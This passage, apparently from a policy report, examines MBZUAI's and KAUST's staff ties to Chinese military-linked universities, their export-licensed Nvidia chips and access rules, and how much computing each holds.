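Yu gives two examples of people who went from MBZUAI to one of the Seven Sons. Guan Dayan was a research scientist in Abu Dhabi from March 2022 to July 2023, then became an associate professor at Harbin Institute of Technology. Xie Guo-Sen worked at MBZUAI from 2020 to 2022 and is now a professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Two people hardly amount to the "career pipeline" Yu describes, though there may be others she didn't find.

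Simultaneous ties to MBZUAI and a restricted Chinese university are a more serious matter. Xiong Huan was an assistant professor at MBZUAI while also a professor at Harbin Institute of Technology, a post that his MBZUAI biography left out. Zheng Peng was a research assistant at MBZUAI while he was a graduate student under a professor at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Huang Lei of Beihang did part of the research on whitening as a visiting scholar in Abu Dhabi. Such ties make it hard to distinguish MBZUAI's staff from those of restricted universities. Xing has said that he fully disclosed his two jobs, but he has not said whether Xiong did the same, or what access visitors from the Seven Sons had.

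Yu also counts people who only studied at one of the Seven Sons, including a scientist in MBZUAI's French laboratory who took a bachelor's degree at Harbin in 2013. These are large universities that teach many ordinary subjects, and a first degree from one of them a decade ago is weak evidence of a person's present loyalties or work. But MBZUAI did recruit from them deliberately. Shao Ling went to Beijing Institute of Technology in October 2019 to promote MBZUAI's scholarships.

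### Counting Chinese faculty and students

Masa Rick went through MBZUAI's staff directory and found that 25 of its 77 faculty members, about a third, came from mainland China. The article says Chinese researchers "dominate" the faculty, which is too strong for a third.

According to the list of degrees at the end of the article, 13 of the 25, including Xing, hold doctorates from American universities, and most of the others earned theirs in Europe, Australia, Singapore or Hong Kong. One earned a doctorate at KAUST. Only one has a doctorate solely from a mainland Chinese university, Northwestern Polytechnical, which is one of the Seven Sons. Two more took first degrees at Seven Sons universities. The typical Chinese professor at MBZUAI therefore left China to study and then chose Abu Dhabi over returning. Masa Rick suggests they choose MBZUAI because it offers good facilities without the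 growing suspicion of espionage that Chinese scientists face in the United States.

In July 2025, Xing also argued in Goldman's (2025) Fortune newsletter, *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, that leading AI engineers of Chinese origin in the United States owe their standing to the training and jobs they had there. He said "There is no AI war" and described the United States as far ahead of China, which he said was held back by censorship and limited hardware. His remark about engineers can support either side, because it makes the Chinese-born faculty look like products of American education but also suggests that they could pass on the training that made them valuable.

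Only rough figures are available for students. An admissions officer in China told Masa Rick privately that about 30% of the student body was mainland Chinese. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, said in its summary of a Bloomberg feature on the university that most students come from four countries, including China. It also reported MBZUAI's figure that 70% of graduates stay in the UAE. Given these figures, nearly all Chinese graduates could have stayed or nearly all could have gone home. A breakdown of graduates by nationality and next employer would be far more useful.

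Nationality is poor evidence of a security risk. In the Q&A, Xing warned that suspicion could unfairly target people for their "ethnicity, educational history or national origin". This is a fair objection to arguing from the faculty count, but a weaker one to evidence about joint posts and papers with military institutions.

*MBZUAI University Ties to China and Russia* (June 2025), by the American analysis firm Exovera, calls the university a "nexus" of American, Chinese and Russian collaboration. It points to faculty members' affiliations with Russian firms that it describes as defence-related. On China, it cites Xing's academic and business connections, along with joint laboratories and start-ups. Like Yu, Exovera describes what could happen, concluding that the UAE could "potentially" become a route for indirect contact between American researchers and sanctioned organisations, and that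 future cooperation "may inadvertently" transfer technology.

### Whether American universities do the same

Xing's broadest defence is that MBZUAI behaves like any good international university. Bloomberg Law's *UAE's AI University Aims to Become Stanford of the Gulf* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly told Bloomberg he wants to build the Stanford of the Gulf. American universities do have research ties to China. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group based in New York, found that MIT, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Berkeley were among the American institutions that had published dozens of papers with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Since 2020, the institute's director has been a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state company behind a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. The institute has acknowledged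 support from the US National Science Foundation 13 times and from the Office of Naval Research once.

MBZUAI is not unusual in having ties to China, but that does not make them safe, and the Select Committee regards American ties as a danger too. In September 2024, it and the House education committee reported that over about a decade US defence or intelligence money had supported nearly 9,000 papers with co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 of the papers had co-authors in China's defence research and industrial base. In October 2026 the Select Committee asked for restrictions on 58 more Chinese schools. Pentagon audits have ended more than 80 collaborations. The Select Committee can therefore criticise MBZUAI without holding it to a special standard, and pointing out that such ties are common will not persuade people who want to end them everywhere.

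At least 22% of the American papers the committee counted had a co-author with links to China's defence sector, compared with 19% of Guizani's 167 papers. The comparison is crude, because the committee counted only papers with US defence or intelligence funding, covered many fields, and used its own definition of China's defence sector. Still, the similar percentages are a reason to doubt that Guizani's share is extraordinary.

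A proper test would compare MBZUAI with, say, the computer science departments at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT over the same years. It would measure what share of each one's papers in the same fields had a co-author at a PLA institution, and separately what share had one at the Seven Sons. The share matters more than the count, because a department with 100 such papers out of 5,000 has a lower rate (2%) than one with 25 out of 500 (5%). The test should leave out papers that staff wrote before they joined, and show MBZUAI's result with and without Guizani, who could account for much of it alone. Similar rates for joint appointments and for moves to restricted universities would help, because those ties pass on more unpublished knowledge than a paper does. Neither Yu nor Xing offers any such figures.

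Even if the rates were equal, the Pentagon could audit an American university that takes its money and make it drop a partner, but it would have no such power over a university funded by the UAE government. American partners may have some leverage. In October 2025 MIT's computing college started a joint research programme with MBZUAI (Park, 2025, *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration*). MIT could make its participation conditional on disclosure of outside posts and of work with the PLA.

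## Who can use the restricted chips at KAUST and MBZUAI

*Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, Financial Times, 2023) reports that KAUST staff feared losing the American chips for their next supercomputer because of the university's Chinese ties. One of them said that many colleagues had complained to the university's leaders because they "don't want to upset the US government".

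The report centred on AceGPT, an Arabic-focused language model. Jinchao Xu, an American-Chinese mathematician at KAUST, launched it with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Neither partner is one of the Seven Sons.

The newspaper also reported that 20% of KAUST's students, 34% of its postdoctoral researchers and 9% of its faculty were Chinese. Postdocs often run a group's experiments, so a ban on Chinese users would probably disrupt KAUST's computing more than one would expect from the faculty figure. A member of staff added that Chinese universities offered cheap interns and students for routine work, including testing the chips. This arrangement is more relevant to access than the percentages are, because an intern may still belong to a Chinese institution.

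KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and "had not been run on Kaust supercomputer Shaheen II". That leaves open whether the project used the university's AI chips, because Shaheen II was built from ordinary processors. Lee (2023), in *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East*, lists a separate cluster called Ibex as the university's machine for AI. Ibex has 248 A100s, according to the node counts in KAUST's *Compute Nodes*. AceGPT would not have needed a huge machine, since its developers started from Meta's Llama 2 and made versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, according to *ALLaM* (2024), a paper on a later Arabic model. It is not known whether they used Ibex. If they did, it was probably lawful, because US law did little to restrict the use of chips in Saudi Arabia at the time.

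KAUST's president in 2023, Tony Chan, had been building ties with Shenzhen universities and had co-written an essay arguing that America should stop trying to prevent China's rise. In October 2024, soon after taking office, his successor, Edward Byrne, signalled that KAUST would put American technology first and cut Chinese ties if they endangered its chip supply, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. Earlier that year, Washington had curtailed shipments of advanced Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia because of the kingdom's closeness to China, as Semafor reported in *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia*. KAUST is not known to have ended any particular partnership because of Byrne's promise.

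### Shaheen III and its licence

The staff were worried about Shaheen III, a supercomputer that KAUST ordered from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in 2022. The order included 704 nodes, each with four Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and HPE expected the whole system to be running in 2023, according to insideHPC's *Shaheen III*. A Grace Hopper, or GH200, combines a general-purpose processor with an H100. By September 2023, Lee's slides gave 2024 as the date for the Grace Hopper nodes.

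KAUST finally took ownership of the 2,800 chips in October 2025. The university said in *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) that the transfer complied fully with the conditions of a BIS export licence. It planned to let its faculty use the chips from early 2026 for work including Arabic language models, climate simulation and medical imaging.

The GH200s therefore arrived about two years late, and KAUST has not explained why. Likely reasons are the licence requirement that took effect in November 2023 and the slowdown in approvals in 2024. The GH200 was also a new product when KAUST ordered it, which may have contributed to the delay.

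BIS's approval is good evidence that KAUST acquired the chips legally, but weaker evidence about who uses them, because neither BIS nor KAUST has published the licence conditions. The information KAUST gives its users is the best public guide to those conditions.

### What KAUST's rules allow

KAUST (2024) issued terms on 7 March 2024 that limited its computers to listed fields such as solar energy, desalination, crops and Red Sea ecology. The list did not name AI. In October the university replaced the single list with looser rules. KAUST's *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024) opened Ibex to any research that export controls and university policy permit, and added data science and nanoelectronics to the fields allowed on Shaheen III. Both versions forbid work on weapons, national security or intelligence, and the October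 version also forbids "military" work in general.

Neither version excludes people for being Chinese citizens. KAUST sorts countries into "computer tiers" taken from US export regulations, and admits organisations and citizens from Tier 3, which includes China, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia itself.

The KAUST rule that matters for the PLA bars access by any organisation or person on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists, including the Entity List. The October version allows exceptions only for those whose sole listing is on the Unverified List, so the Seven Sons do not qualify. BIS uses the Unverified List for parties whose legitimacy it has been unable to confirm.

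The October rules cover Ibex and the part of Shaheen III that runs on ordinary processors, but not the GH200s, which arrived a year later. KAUST's current documentation, *Shaheen III GPU*, refers users to a separate "GPU access policy" but does not reproduce it. According to the documentation, users outside the campus first connect to a private network, then open a virtual desktop with a password and a second check through the Duo app, and then reach the machine. KAUST restricts access for users travelling in Group D:5 countries, which include China.

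As an example, suppose that a Chinese postdoc employed by KAUST is working with a colleague at Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons.

| Machine | AI chips | The postdoc | The colleague at Beihang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex | 248 A100s and some older models | Can have an account | Cannot have an account |
| Shaheen III, ordinary processors | None | Can have an account on an approved project | Cannot have an account |
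| Shaheen III, GPU partition | 2,800 GH200s | Probably eligible, but the full policy is not public | Almost certainly barred, but the full policy is not public |
| Orix, a rented cloud cluster | 64 H100s and 64 H200s | Can apply, but only for internal projects | Cannot have an account or take part in the project |

The postdoc needs little more than KAUST credentials and a supervisor to use Ibex, with a limit of 24 GPUs at a time (KAUST, *Ibex*). Access to Shaheen III's ordinary processors requires a faculty member to apply for a project and each user to have an individual account. Larger projects go through technical and scientific reviews before a committee decides (Hadri, *Shaheen III Access*, 2025). The application form, KAUST's *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025), requires the employer and citizenship of every user and outside collaborator. Applicants must also state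 whether they have done research for military or intelligence purposes. The postdoc's supervisor would therefore have to name the colleague at Beihang, though the check depends on the supervisor answering honestly.

The colleague fails the screening because Beihang is on the Entity List. Coming to Saudi Arabia as a business visitor would not give the colleague access to Shaheen III, because KAUST treats business visitors as outsiders and requires an application from their home organisation.

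It is less clear whether the postdoc could run the colleague's code on Ibex and send the results to Beijing, without the colleague ever logging in. KAUST's published rules for Ibex and Shaheen III restrict who holds an account and what the work is for, but do not specify whether running a job on behalf of a listed university counts as giving it access. If the project had no military purpose, the rules as written might allow it.

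KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) requires applicants to accept that no project with outside collaborators, even informal ones, can run on the machines, and that KAUST logs and monitors their use. A similar ban may apply to the GH200s, KAUST's best chips, which would rule out using them for joint experiments with Beihang. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does without seeing the access policy or the licence.

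Joint appointments are another gap in KAUST's rules. If the postdoc also held a post at Beihang, they would be an employee of both KAUST and a listed organisation, and the rules do not specify which status counts. KAUST can refuse anyone it finds to be supporting military work, but someone would first have to notice the second job.

### MBZUAI's chips and its assurances

Xing wrote in August 2024 that MBZUAI had procured its chips "through legal channels" and maintained "rigorous controls over access and use". The claim about legal procurement is easy to believe for the older chips. A Chinese source quoted by Masa Rick said the university had more than 800 Nvidia GPUs, including 400 A100s.

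Lee's 2023 slides give an inventory that fits this figure. They list 25 DGX-2 servers with 16 of Nvidia's older V100s each, or 400 V100s in total. They also list 64 nodes with four A100s each and 18 other DGX servers. If those 18 were the version with eight A100s, the total is exactly 400 A100s. HPE's *MBZUAI advances the UAE’s National Strategy for AI with new supercomputer* (2022) had announced a machine with 384 A100s for MBZUAI, and it is unclear how that order relates to the inventory. In any case, "legal" was an easy standard to meet before the licence requirement of November 2023.

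MBZUAI has gained a lot of computing power since then. Its job advertisement *HPC Engineer* says its Institute of Foundation Models works "across thousands of GPUs". The institute's output is also evidence of this growth. *K2-V2* (2025) presents a language model that the institute built from scratch and that outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters. Training a model of about that size on, say, 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) would take 400 A100s nearly three years.

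The advertisement doesn't give the location or owner of the thousands of GPUs. MBZUAI also rents computing, and its main cloud provider is Amazon's AWS. Advanced chips delivered to the university in Abu Dhabi after November 2023 would have needed a licence, but a cluster rented in the United States would not. Xing's letter predates K2-V2 by more than a year, so it may not cover the chips that matter most now.

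His second claim is harder to check. MBZUAI's *HPC Service and Management* describes a team that manages permissions for "individual and collaborative research efforts". The manuals are on a site that opens only from the campus network. Another advertisement, MBZUAI's *HPC Lead*, mentions allocating one institute's computing to "approved external partners", but does not specify who approves them or whether anyone checks them against the Entity List. MBZUAI is not known to have published eligibility rules like KAUST's, or an audit of its machines. Many universities keep such documents internal, so this does not suggest that the controls are weak. But without them, outsiders cannot work through the Beihang example at MBZUAI, where the question is more pressing because some staff and visitors have had ties to the Seven Sons while at MBZUAI.

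Xing also asked how access at MBZUAI differs from the access that foreign students have at American universities. For students it is much the same, since a Chinese student at Stanford can also train a model on an A100. But, as with joint papers, US authorities have less power over a university in Abu Dhabi. Xing's other defence was that MBZUAI's work is open source. However, because the university released K2-V2's weights and training data, a laboratory in China can use the model without access to the GPUs that trained it.

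### How much computing the universities have

A rough measure of a cluster is the number of operations it can perform in a month of training. Nvidia gives peak speeds for 16-bit numbers of 312 trillion operations per second for an A100, about 989 trillion for a GH200 and about 2,500 trillion for each processor in its GB300 systems. Training runs achieve only part of the peak, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so for 400 A100s the sum is

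400 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

For scale, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, based on its developer's figures for its size and training data. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

| Chips | Operations in 30 days | Time to train DeepSeek-V3 | Time to train Grok 4 |
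|---|---|---|---|
| 400 A100s (MBZUAI's older stock) | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2 years | 320 years |
| 2,800 GH200s (KAUST) | 2.9 × 10^24 | 5 weeks | 14 years |
| 35,000 GB300s (G42 or Humain) | 9 × 10^25 | 1 day | 5 to 6 months |

The last row uses the number of chips the Commerce Department approved for each company in November 2025 and counts each GB300 as one processor. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors. If the approvals refer to those modules, the capacity would be double.

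Neither university could train a model like Grok 4 on these chips in a useful amount of time. KAUST's machine is large by academic standards, with more than twice as many GPUs as the 1,144 in Harvard's *Kempner AI Cluster*. But its GH200s have about 3% of the capacity approved for G42 alone. Policymakers worried about China training frontier models in the Gulf should look first at companies such as G42.

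KAUST's whole GPU partition could train DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best models in China two years ago, in five weeks. The job would be hard to hide because it would occupy every GPU in the partition, and users need special permission for more than 64.

MBZUAI's 400 A100s come to a sixth of the threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule, so the university could lend all of them to a Chinese university without reaching it. KAUST would reach the threshold by lending about 27% of its GH200s.

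### What a few chips can do

Military research may need far less computing than a frontier model. In 2026 Bloomberg reviewed procurement records and found at least seven Chinese universities with military ties seeking access to Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, wanted to rent the chips through their cybersecurity schools. Many of the military-linked institutions in the records sought small quantities, such as a single server with eight GPUs.

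Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said that one such server is enough to adapt a leading open-weight Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and that H200 chips would do the work much faster than Chinese ones. Nvidia called it "silly" to think that China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when the country has millions of its own. Both can be right, because a military that does not depend on American chips could still finish a project sooner with them. Bloomberg found no breach of export controls, and it was unclear whether any of the universities had obtained H200s.

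If Deng is right, the size of the Gulf machines is little reassurance. KAUST's ordinary limit of 64 GH200s per user equals eight of those servers, and the Ibex limit equals three. MBZUAI's 400 A100s are far too few for a frontier model but more than enough for the projects that worry Yu. An inspector who counted the processors would find nothing wrong, because none would be missing.

But small quantities are also easier to get in China. Reuters found that Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025 and that Beihang bought a workstation with four in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million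 between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

A laboratory that can buy its own server has less reason to seek an account in the Gulf. Using computers at KAUST or MBZUAI would cost less and leave no purchase record in China. But the work would run on a foreign operator's machine, where administrators might log every job, and a team designing weapons would have good reason to avoid that.
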